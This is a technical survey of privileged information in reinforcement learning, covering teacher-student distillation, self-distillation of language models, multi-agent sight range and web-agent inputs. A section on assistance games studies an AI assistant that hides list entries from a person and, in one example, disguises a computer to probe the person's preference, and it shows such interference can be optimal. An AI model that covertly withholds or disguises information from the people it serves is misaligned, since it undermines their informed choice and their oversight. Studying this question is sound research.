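The average also ignores the size of the rewards. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example in which a reward is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and is worth 2 on the left and 1 on the right. A student that imitates a perfect teacher opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would earn 1 on average. Always taking the teacher's most frequent action would solve the parcel robot's problem, but it doesn't help here because the teacher chooses both doors equally often.

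In another version, the reward for choosing the correct door is 1, whichever door it is, and the agent can first listen to find out which one is correct, which reduces its reward by 0.1. The teacher already observes the correct door, so it never listens, and the student never learns to. The student guesses and gets an average reward of 0.5, when it could get 0.9 by listening first.

### A perfect teacher that changes nothing

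Feng and colleagues also construct a case in which the teacher always succeeds and the student learns nothing. The student writes a string of T bits, and a checker accepts the string only if all its bits are equal. At first, the student chooses each bit at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Two of the 2^T strings are correct, so it succeeds with probability 2/2^T = 2^(1−T), or 1 in 512 for T = 10.

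The teacher receives one hidden bit, B, the last bit of the string the student has just written. The teacher writes B at every position, so its string is always constant and correct.

Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at each position of the student's own string. When the student chooses bit t, it has only its earlier bits, which are coin tosses and carry no information about B. Over many strings, the teacher's probabilities therefore average one half for 0 and one half for 1, whatever the student has written so far. The student already chooses each bit with these probabilities, so training changes nothing and its success rate stays at 2^(1−T) even with unlimited data.

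The student has the information it needs, since it could choose the first bit at random, copy it to the end, and succeed every time. It can't learn this strategy from the teacher's advice on the strings the student writes, because the teacher still recommends B after the bits 0, 1, 1. A student that cloned strings written by the teacher would learn to copy, because in those strings the first bit is random and every later bit equals the one before. Training only on the expert's runs would therefore solve the problem here, although it caused much of the trouble in the driving examples.

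A teacher's success rate therefore poorly predicts how much its student will improve. Feng and colleagues prove that the shifts in the teacher's advice that remain after averaging are those that, on average, make the student's own next choice more likely to lead to success.

### Imitating a teacher or learning directly

An engineer with a simulator can also train the policy without a teacher, by reinforcement learning on the policy's ordinary observations, but a teacher can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In some tasks, the last L observations and actions reveal the state, but a learner that never receives the state can need a number of samples that grows as A^L, where A is the number of actions. With four actions and L = 10, A^L is about a million. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) cites an algorithm by Cai and colleagues that avoids this exponential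 growth by using the state during training.

That guarantee assumes that recent observations identify the state perfectly, and Song and colleagues found signs that this fails in simulated walking tasks. They therefore studied a *perturbed block MDP*, in which state s produces observation x with probability

O(x | s) = (1 − δ) Õ(x | s) + δ E(x | s),

where Õ never gives two states the same observation, as in an ordinary block MDP, and E can be anything. A sensor that reports the true state at least 99% of the time is an example with δ = 0.01.

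Imitation requires the student to be nearly certain of the state, so that it can do what the teacher would do. Reinforcement learning requires only that the last L observations lead to about the same belief state as the full history, even if that belief is uncertain. Song and colleagues prove that these two beliefs differ by at most 2√S(8δ)^(L/2), where S is the number of states. At δ = 0.01, each additional observation shrinks this bound by a factor of about 3.5, whether or not the environment is stochastic.

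How certain the student can be about the state depends on how random the environment is. If every action has a fixed outcome, evidence about the state accumulates. An idealized student with unlimited data, using the last L observations, then loses at most about δ + H√S(8δ)^(L/2) in an episode of H steps, up to constant factors. If outcomes are random at every step, older observations become less informative about the current state. In the extreme case, each new state is completely random and older observations are useless. With δ = 0.01, a student that misreads 1% of states then has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps, however many past observations it receives.

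The proof for the random case limits how closely any policy can match the teacher's behavior, including one trained with reinforcement learning. The evidence that reinforcement learning earns more reward in such cases comes from experiments. Song and colleagues simulated a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. They trained the teacher on the state and the student with DAgger, in which the student acts and the teacher supplies the correct action for each situation the student reaches.

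Without motor noise, this student did better than direct reinforcement learning on all three bodies and took less computing time. Plain cloning of the teacher's recorded runs did about as well as the student only on the walker. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the actions of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning did better than the student at the higher noise levels, and its advantage generally grew with the noise. Adding more past frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help the student.

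When the student's environment had a noise level of 0.2, some teachers trained under more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at that level, clearly on the humanoid and slightly on the dog. The advantage disappeared when the student's environment had no noise. A teacher trained under heavy noise tends to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses them.

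The theory explains only part of the results. Song and colleagues estimated how much older frames add to the last few in each task. By this measure, the dog task should have been the hardest for reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning came closest to the best result there.

### Keeping the teacher within the student's reach

A teacher that trains alone can end up with a policy that no student could follow. Li and colleagues train the two together, in a method they call guided policy optimization:

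1. The teacher, which they call the guider, receives the full state and collects experience.
2. It improves its policy by a small step of reinforcement learning.
3. The student trains to imitate the improved guider.
4. The method resets the guider's policy to the student's, and the cycle repeats.

With the doors that pay 2 and 1, suppose both policies start by opening the left door half the time. A small step might raise the guider's chance of opening the left door to 55% when the reward is there. When the reward is on the right, it is half as large, so the step is too, and the chance falls only to 47.5%. The student averages the two and opens the left door 51.25% of the time. The guider is then reset to the student's policy, and over many rounds the student comes to open the left door every time. Without the resets, the guider would learn to open the correct door every time, and the student's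 average would return to 50%.

Li and colleagues prove that with exact resets, the student's policy changes just as if it had been trained by reinforcement learning. The advantage is that the guider does the noisy part, learning from rewards, with full information, while the student only has to imitate it. In practice, they replace the exact reset with a limit on how far the guider may stray from the student, and they also train the student partly by reinforcement learning.

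Guided policy optimization generally came first in tests on simulated bodies whose policies received noisy readings and no joint velocities, followed by reinforcement learning with a better-informed critic. Methods that used a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the bodies, and their results worsened quickly as the noise increased. Guided policy optimization also did best on most of 15 memory tasks, mainly card and board games. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on a hard counting task, where the student's memory network could not retain the information that the guider's guidance depended on. Allowing the guider to differ more from the student helped on easy memory tasks and hurt on hard ones.

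### Language models taught by a copy that has the solution

Since early 2026, researchers have applied the teacher-student design to language models under the name *on-policy self-distillation*. The student model writes an answer to a math problem. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model, and its only advantage is that it receives a worked solution along with the problem. At every position in the student's answer, the teacher computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

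Robert and Qader warn that this can reduce accuracy by up to 17%. The figure comes from Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained five models that reason at length before they answer, and tested them on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change |
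|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

The 17% drop is the worst of five results. It is a relative figure, equal to 6.4 percentage points, and an average over the three competitions. On one of them, AIME 2025, the smallest model fell from 39.8% to 30.2%, a relative drop of 24%.

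Several comparisons suggest that the solution caused the harm. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from the larger Qwen3-8B and neither had the solution, its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher had the solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%. Giving a teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution. The trained models did as well as before training, or better, when their reasoning was limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and did worse only at limits of 32,000 or more.

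Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher with the solution discourages the student from reconsidering. The teacher assigned low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe" at points where the student had stopped to reconsider, even in an attempt that reached the correct answer. After training with the informed Qwen3-8B teacher, the student used "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 3.85. This teacher resembles the one that never listens at the doors, because a model that has the answer gains nothing from checking its work. Kaur and colleagues say their evidence does not establish that this caused the lower accuracy.

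Qiu and Agarwal (*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, 2026) confirm that a teacher can use a solution well and still teach badly. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in 12 attempts, giving it the solution raised its accuracy from 0% to 58.6%. Yet when the three teachers tested were given the solution and judged partial answers that contained a mistake, none recognized more than 25.5% of those answers as wrong.

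Other students were trained with teachers that had only the problem, not the solution. When students answered without a separate reasoning phase, these students scored 15.2 points higher at the 4B size and 8.6 points higher at 8B than students whose teachers had the solution. With a reasoning phase, the differences were small and neither kind of teacher was consistently better. The largest gains came when the teacher used its reasoning mode and the student did not, so the students were not learning from the solution.

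The solution makes the most difference where the student is already failing. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) cut off attempts by Qwen3-1.7B partway and let the model continue with or without the solution. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the correct answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. In ordinary self-distillation, about 70% of the training attempts never reach a correct answer, so most of the advice depends on information that the student lacks.

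Hossain and colleagues therefore trained only on attempts that reached the correct answer, and gave the teacher another of the model's own attempts in place of the solution. This raised accuracy by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, while the gain from ordinary self-distillation fell from 3.05 points for the 1.7B model to 0.14 for the 8B model. However, their method has to generate many more attempts.

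Not every study finds harm. Feng and colleagues tested ordinary self-distillation on Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, and accuracy rose from 38.6% to 42.8%, whereas Kaur and colleagues had found a fall on competitions of the same names. Feng and colleagues made 100 updates and capped each token's influence, while Kaur and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems with a different measure of divergence. The cap may matter a great deal, since Hossain and colleagues found that a similar one removes more than 90% of the teacher's upward pull, but nobody has tested whether it explains the disagreement. Robert and Qader found that two runs differing only in random sampling can be 15 points apart on a benchmark of 30 questions, though Kaur and colleagues repeated their training three times and every run ended below its starting point.

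Privileged information has helped language models when the teacher stays close to the student. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and serve retail customers with software tools. A single model served as both teacher and student. As teacher, it also saw a record of a stronger model's actions, without the reasoning behind them, and a penalty kept its behavior close to the student's, much as in guided policy optimization. This method outperformed the usual one of training on a stronger model's outputs and then applying reinforcement learning, even when the usual method had the stronger model's full reasoning.

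Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it after training. They rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to give a teacher. This fits a study by Yu and colleagues, in which giving the teacher the final answer worked worse than giving it no extra information. But Kaur and colleagues found the final answer less harmful than a full solution, so the ranking is uncertain. Robert and Qader's conclusion is about imitation, and privileged information can also help a learner that doesn't imitate a teacher.

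### Finding a policy that needs no observations

Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, trained an agent on a real physical system, a cylinder in a tabletop water channel. The agent controls how the cylinder spins. In some runs its reward was for raising the drag on the cylinder, and in others for lowering it. It always received the measured drag, its last command and the motor's speed. Half the agents also received a detailed map of the flow behind the cylinder, computed from camera images. Each agent trained for an hour, with ten runs per condition:

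| Condition | Change when raising drag | Change when lowering drag |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the flow map | +25.5% | −32.4% |
| Agent without the flow map | +1.8% | −31.4% |
| Recorded actions of the agent with the map, replayed without observations | +23.2% | −32.1% |

No agent without the map learned to raise the drag. But if the water has settled beforehand, a fixed list of commands does almost as well as the agent with the map. The agents without the map could have carried out such a list, since it needs no observations. The map therefore helped mainly with learning and made little difference to the achievable value.

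Terpin and D'Andrea offer evidence that the cause is a delay. Drag fell at first in 94% of the runs they analyzed, and in 96% of the runs that ended with a lasting increase. An agent trained to raise drag is therefore penalized before it is rewarded, while an agent trained to lower it is rewarded at once. The map may help because it shows changes in the flow before they lead to a reward.

### Critics that receive more than the actor

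An asymmetric actor-critic avoids the averaging problem because its actor has no teacher to copy. A critic with the hidden information can also correct a bad learning signal. In Gözel's control problem, the learner converged to the best policy once its critic received the full state, even though its actor did not receive it.

But a critic that receives only the state can mislead an actor that has a memory. Suppose that the two doors both give a reward of 1 when correct, and that listening gives a reward of −0.1. Suppose also that the current policy seldom listens, opens the correct door if it has listened, and otherwise opens one at random. Its expected return is about 0.5 before listening and 1 afterwards, so the advantage of listening is −0.1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. Listening changes what the agent knows but not the state, so the critic must give the same value v before and after. If the learner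 bootstraps after one step, it estimates the advantage of listening as −0.1 + v − v = −0.1, and the actor learns not to listen.

In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) identified this kind of flaw in a standard version of the design. They proposed a critic V(h, s) that receives both the agent's history h and the state s. In the example, this critic can assign 0.5 before listening and 1 afterwards, which gives listening its true value of 0.4. Their experiments, in environments that hide much of the state, confirmed the problems with state-only critics and the benefits of V(h, s). Gözel's critic did not need the history because the actor there had no memory, and its action depended only on a quantity that was part of the state.

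*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that the critic can receive any signal that depends on the state, not just the full state, without biasing the actor's updates. To guide the choice of signal, it proposes two ways to measure how much a signal helps to estimate values. The theory of why such critics speed up learning is incomplete. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), the first analyses assumed access to the full state, and there is still no detailed explanation of why privileged information helps agents that learn a world model.

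*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also studies critics that receive every teammate's observations, and it recommends giving the critic both history and state. This critic did about as well as simpler ones in most of the paper's test environments, and it usually did better in tasks that were more complicated or hid more of the state.

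## Several agents: wider views and shared information

Centralized critics give a team shared information only during training. Designers can also widen what each agent observes while it acts, or tell every agent the same fact. A wider view can make learning harder for a team, as it can for a single agent. Extra information can also leave agents worse off, even if they reason perfectly, because other agents respond to it.

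### Sight range in StarCraft

Researchers often test cooperating agents on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. All the agents receive the same reward. An agent observes the position, health and type of every unit within its *sight range*. The default range is 9, and units can shoot to a distance of 6.

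Liao, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams with ranges of 9, 15 and 21. They used QMIX, a method in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions from its own observations. During training, a separate mixing network combines these estimates into one value for the team, and it also receives a description of the whole battle, the team state. These are the average win rates over five runs:

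| Battle | Range 9 | Range 15 | Range 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 71.6% | 49.8% | 29.2% |
| Mixed team of 10 against 12 | 69.0% | 57.2% | 19.0% |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 45.2% | 23.4% | 12.0% |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 40.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 10.2% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 85.4% | 80.8% | 78.4% |

An agent with a range of 21 could ignore every unit beyond 9, so the achievable value did not fall. The enemy program also doesn't respond to what the agents observe, so the drop in performance comes from learning. Its size varies widely between runs. For the Stalkers at range 15, the standard deviation was 41 percentage points, so some runs probably learned to win while others hardly learned at all.

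The best range also depends on how long the team has trained. In a foraging game on a 10-by-10 grid, where agents must cooperate to pick up food, a range of 2 cells was best after 2 million steps, followed by 4 and then 6. By the end of training, the agents with a range of 2 had stopped improving, and those with 4 and 6 had overtaken them. François-Lavet and colleagues similarly found that the best history length rose with the amount of data.

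### Letting a bandit choose the range

Liao and colleagues treat the choice of range as a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. At the start of each episode, their method gives every candidate range d a score:

score(d) = average return with d + 2 × √( ln(min(e, w)) / N(d) ).

Here e is the episode number, and w is a window of the 5,000 most recent episodes. The average covers only episodes in that window, and N(d) is how many of them used range d. All agents use the highest-scoring range for one episode and learn from that episode as usual. After training, the team keeps the range with the best recent average.

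The second term makes the method go back to ranges it has rarely used. With a full window, a range used in 100 of the last 5,000 episodes gets a bonus of 0.58, and one used in 2,500 gets 0.12. Returns lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the method will prefer the less used range unless its average return is at least 0.47 lower. The payoffs change as the agents improve, so the window excludes old results, which would favor ranges that worked well early in training.

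When it could choose ranges up to 21, the method won 71.2% of the Stalker battles and 71.4% of the mixed battles, compared with 29.2% and 19.0% for a fixed range of 21. In the hardest foraging task, it raised the share of food collected from 34% to 80%. It tended to choose short ranges first and longer ones later, but in a warehouse task with two robots it settled on a range of 1 cell. In foraging, a fixed schedule from short to long ranges also beat a constant long range, but its performance dropped at every switch and the bandit did better.

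The benefit is smaller when the default range already works. With a range of 9, the Stalker team won 71.6% of its games without the bandit and 67.6% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. A longer list of candidate ranges also slowed training in the foraging game.

### Repeated information in the team state

In these experiments, widening the agents' view also added repeated information to the team state. StarCraft can supply a complete state, but Liao and colleagues built one by joining all the agents' observations, as designers must when no complete state is available. With eight Marines against nine, each agent's observation has entries for 16 other units, so the joined state has 128 entries for a battle with 17 units. A short sight range leaves many of these entries blank, while a long one fills them with copies of the same facts, each measured from a different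 agent's position.

When Liao and colleagues repeated this battle with the state that the game supplies, the decline with longer ranges was much less noticeable. In another test, they let every agent observe the whole map and varied how many agents' observations went into the team state. One observation would have been nearly enough, yet the win rate fell significantly as they added more. Much of the harm in StarCraft therefore seems to come from the input to the mixing network, which the agents don't use when they act.

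Repetition cannot explain all of the harm. When Liao and colleagues trained agents independently in the foraging and warehouse tasks, with no mixing network or team state, agents with long ranges still tended to do worse. In the warehouse, the observation describes every cell in view, so widening the range from 3 to 5 raises the number of cells from 49 to 121. With QMIX, the two robots in the smaller warehouse completed 5.8 deliveries per episode at range 3 and 1.5 at range 5.

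### When a wider view helps

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration*, found the opposite trend in a StarCraft task that depends on finding the enemy. One flying scout and ten ground units must destroy a single enemy that starts in one of the four corners of the map. In training, the scout starts in the same corner as the enemy. They trained QMIX with six sight ranges, then also tested it with the scout starting near the center, far from the enemy:

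| Sight range | Win rate, training positions | Win rate, scout starting near the center |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 51.2% |
| 15 | 66.7% | 35.1% |
| 20 | 72.2% | 9.0% |
| 25 | 95.1% | 20.7% |
| 30 | 98.9% | 48.5% |

With the training positions, every increase in range helped. With the scout near the center, a range of 20 did far worse than a range of 10. A likely reason is that the scout's position in training indicates where the enemy is, so ground units that can see the scout from far away learn to go to it. With a range of 30, they can usually see the enemy directly. If so, the wider view exposed the agents to a misleading cue like the one that made Zhao's robots fail when their table changed height.

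Widening the view also helped when agents could see only a short distance. *CTDS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) trained QMIX on a battle between two large Colossus units and 64 Zerglings, with sight ranges from 1 to 8. The win rate rose with the range, but by less at each step. An agent with a range of 2 can't see most of the enemies within shooting distance, so a wider view gives it information it needs for its next action. Between 9 and 21, a wider view mostly adds units that are too far away to shoot.

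Zhao, Hu and colleagues also trained agents with unlimited sight, then trained agents with a sight range of 2 to reproduce their value estimates. Across five battles, the agents with unlimited sight had an average win rate of 59.6%. The agents trained to reproduce their estimates averaged 42.1%, and agents with a range of 2 that learned without this help averaged 25.4%. Unlimited sight therefore does not by itself hinder learning, at least compared with a very short range.

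The most recent comparison finds no consistent trend. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, trained QMIX three times for each of three ranges. They also had an AI coding agent read the game's source code and write a policy as an ordinary program for range 9, which they then ran unchanged at the other ranges:

| Battle | Policy | Range 5 | Range 9 | Range 15 |
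|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | QMIX | 83.7% | 69.8% | 66.0% |
| | Program | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 Marines against 9 | QMIX | 95.3% | 94.8% | 96.7% |
| | Program | 4.0% | 85.3% | 97.7% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | QMIX | 31.0% | 6.3% | 21.7% |
| | Program | 5.7% | 100% | 100% |

The QMIX results for the Stalkers and the last battle vary so much between runs, with standard deviations of up to 54 points, that their differences mean little. The results for the Marines are more precise and show no effect of range, although Liao and colleagues found a large drop in the same battle. The programs did at least as well with the wider view as with the one they were written for, which is what the theory predicts for a policy that already makes good use of its observations. They pick targets by explicit rules, so additional distant units don't disrupt their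 targeting.

Changing a program to use a new view was riskier. When the coding agent revised its Marine program for range 15 without any test battles, the win rate fell from 97.7% to 71.3%.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues also tested single agents in small grid worlds. An agent trained with a deep version of Q-learning crossed a room of moving obstacles in 90.7% of attempts when it observed a 7-by-7 area, and in 4.7% when it observed the whole room. Sight range can therefore greatly affect a single agent's performance, though the effect differed between tasks.

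### What to give the team's critic

Repetition also matters for actor-critic methods. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared inputs for the critic in StarCraft while leaving the actors' observations unchanged:

- All agents' observations joined together worked poorly, especially with many agents. In a battle of 27 Marines against 30, this input has entries for 1,512 units, although only 57 take part.
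- The game's own state worked better but fell short in harder battles. It leaves out facts about the individual agent, such as which actions are available to it.
- The game's state together with the agent's own observation worked well.
- The same combination with repeated facts removed also worked well, and did better in several battles.

In most battles the last two inputs gave nearly the same result. Removing repeated facts raised the win rate from 85.9% to 93.8% when 27 Marines fought 30, and from 63.3% to 84.4% when eight units fought nine and the enemy had one more Zealot. In the second battle, though, the standard deviations were 19 and 34 points.

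In most StarCraft battles, a critic that received only the agent's own observation did about as well as one given extra information. The extra information mattered more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Giving the critic the player's own cards made no real difference with two players, but raised the average score from 20.75 to 23.04 with five.

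### When everyone learns the outcome

In all these tasks, the agents share a reward and face opponents that don't react to what the agents observe. When agents have different interests, information can do harm even if everyone learns and reasons perfectly.

Suppose a coin toss will give 100 to either Ann or Bob and nothing to the other. Each values an amount x at √x, so both dislike risk. If they agree beforehand to split the money, each gets 50 for certain, which is worth √50 ≈ 7.07. If someone announces the result before they can agree, the winner has no reason to share, so each person's expected utility before the announcement is only ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5.

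Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, distinguished what information is worth to one person from what it is worth to everyone. He asked how much a community should pay an outsider to tell all its members at once which future will occur, and concluded that it should pay nothing. The announcement changes who gets the money but not how much there is, and if it comes before people have insured themselves, it also prevents them from doing so.

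The effect on Ann and Bob depends on who learns the result before they decide whether to split, and on who knows about it:

| Who learns the result early | Ann's expected value | Bob's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Ann, without Bob's knowledge | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| Ann, with Bob's knowledge | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

If Ann learns the result secretly, she agrees to split only when she has lost, so the information helps her at Bob's expense. If Bob knows that she has learned it, he refuses to split, because her agreement would mean that he had won. Ann then does worse than if she had learned nothing. Ignoring what she knows wouldn't help unless Bob could be sure she was doing so. The argument for a lone agent fails here because ignoring an observation restores the old outcome only if everyone else behaves as before.

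A binding agreement made before the announcement prevents the loss. Information can also make up for the loss if it is useful enough. If an early announcement gave the winner time to increase the prize, the prize would have to reach 200 for both to be as well off as with insurance, since ½ × √200 ≈ 7.07.

This kind of harm can occur without risk aversion. Suppose two rival companies each earn 4, and each can raid one of the other's two warehouses. Each company keeps goods in only one of its warehouses, and nobody knows which. If a company raids the right warehouse, it earns 2 and its rival loses 4. If it raids the wrong one, it loses 4. An uninformed raid loses 1 on average, so neither company attempts one. If someone announces where both companies keep their goods, a raid earns 2 whatever the rival does. Both companies then raid, and each ends up with 4 + 2 − 4 = 2.

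When an added input lowers an agent's return against other learning agents, retraining the agent against frozen copies of them can show whether the loss comes from their reactions or from the agent's own learning. Frozen copies cannot react to the new input, so any loss that remains must come from the agent's learning.

### When information helps every player

The harm depends on conflicting interests. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the earlier theory. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir studied the value of information in conflicts in 1990, and it is well known that new common knowledge can make all players worse off when their interests compete. In 2003, Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir identified a class of games, including those in which all players receive the same payoff, where more information benefits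 every player in equilibrium.

As with a lone agent, added information cannot make a team's best joint policy worse, because all the members can ignore it together.

The 2003 result covers games in which all players act once, at the same time. Emmons and colleagues consider players who act over many steps and can affect what the others observe. They study *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI assistant share a goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is. In their version, both may observe only part of the state.

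In a simple case, the assistant benefits from revealing more. It tries to install some software, succeeds half the time, and can switch on a log that shows the person whether the installation worked. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without the log, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and earns 0. With the log, the person runs it only after a successful installation and earns 0.5 on average, so the best assistant switches the log on even though it reveals failed installations.

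### Hiding information to share it

Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant *interferes with observations* when it chooses an action that gives the person a less informative signal, in Blackwell's sense, than another action with the same effect on the state and the reward. They show that even a perfect assistant must sometimes do this.

In their example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those work with the person's other software. The assistant knows which ones work but can't tell the person. It can only hide entries from the list. If five versions are available and one works, a person with the full list picks it 20% of the time. If the assistant hides the other four, the person picks it every time. In every optimal pair of policies for this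 game, the assistant has to hide something.

This is consistent with the theory that information never hurts, because the full list is not richer than the filtered one. Hiding entries at random would give the person less information, but when the assistant hides exactly the versions that don't work, the person learns something that the full list doesn't show. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference if interference is defined for the assistant's whole policy. The assistant also has no need to interfere with single observations if it knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can send messages freely. In practice, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues still expect the problem to matter.

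An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, the person chooses between two computers, and the assistant must later choose one for them. The person cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, but both of these are built for ordinary processors. The assistant can disguise one as a graphics machine and learn from the person's choice which type they prefer. This is the best response to a person who picks their favorite option each time. If the person and the assistant can communicate freely, the disguise is unnecessary.

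### People who make mistakes

More information can also hurt a person who reasons imperfectly, even when the assistant has no knowledge to pass on. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's expected value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose that the person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a short summary that identifies the better setting, or a full manual page that also gives its value. At β = 1, the results are:

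| What the person reads | Chance of picking the worse setting | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Full manual page | 13.5% | 3.86 |

With the summary, the person always compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and rarely chooses wrong. With the manual page, the person sometimes learns that the better setting is worth only 1, and in those cases picks the worse one 27% of the time. Each of these mistakes loses little, so the total loss is small, and it depends on the model's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β there is some game in which the best assistant withholds information for this reason.

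They also simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person observes the first number of every product and ignores the second. The assistant observes the second number for some products and can hide products from the person. If the assistant observes none of the second numbers and the person chooses reasonably well, each product it hides lowers the average value of the person's choice. The more second numbers the assistant observes, the more products it should hide.

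If the person chooses almost at random, the assistant should leave only one product visible, even if it knows less than the person does. When the assistant observes two of the second numbers, hiding the other four products raises the average value from about 1.00 to 1.21. Hiding them would do harm if the person reliably picked the highest first number, because that person would average 1.33 from the full list.

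## Language-model agents that read more of the page

A language model, like a person who chooses imperfectly, can do better with a shorter list of options. In a *web agent*, a language model operates a browser to fill in forms, sort lists or order goods, and the developer decides how much of each page the model receives.

Most of the agents discussed so far learned their policy on the task itself, so an extra input could interfere with learning. A web agent's policy comes mostly from the general training of its language model, which usually ends before anyone decides what the agent will observe. In that case, extra text can't change what the model has learned, so any harm it does arises while the model reads the text and picks an action.

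### What a web agent observes

At each step, a web agent receives some representation of the current page:

- HTML is the code from which the browser builds the page. It contains every element, with its attributes and its place in the page's structure.
- The *accessibility tree* is a compact outline that browsers produce for screen readers. It consists mainly of buttons, links and input fields with their labels.
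- A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it.
- A history adds pages and actions from earlier steps.

If the input is text, the software around the model gives each page element an identifier. The model then names an identifier in its action, for example to click on element 1582 (*What It Is, Not What It Says*, 2026).

The browser derives the accessibility tree from the page's code, so HTML is, roughly, the richer observation. The tree depends on labels that developers often omit. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined two collections of recorded interfaces, and in the newer one about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. Plain text extracted from a page is even shorter than the tree, but according to *Web$hell* (2026) it can lose the structure an agent needs to operate buttons and fields.

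The drawback of HTML is its length. Pages in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the commercial platform ServiceNow, range from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. Developers have therefore usually shortened pages before the model reads them.

### HTML against the accessibility tree

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, tested this practice in April 2026 on 330 WorkArena tasks, ten versions each of 33 task types. An agent had at most 15 steps per task. With GPT-5.1, the accessibility tree led to an average input of 6,720 tokens per step, and HTML to 56,653. These are some of the success rates:

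| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 thinking tokens | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 128 thinking tokens | 28.5% | 34.5% | +6.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
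| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 20.0% | 18.2% | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | −14.6 |

Enomoto and colleagues conclude that more capable models do better with HTML and less capable models do better with the accessibility tree. They count proprietary models as more capable and open-weight models as less capable, although o3-mini, an older and smaller proprietary model, does not fit this division.

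A model's success with the short input, the accessibility tree, did not indicate whether it would gain from HTML. With the accessibility tree, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the larger thinking budget scored within about one point of each other. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b's score fell by 18.8 points and Gemini's rose by 11.2. The gain seems to depend on how well a model handles long inputs, which a test with short ones doesn't measure.

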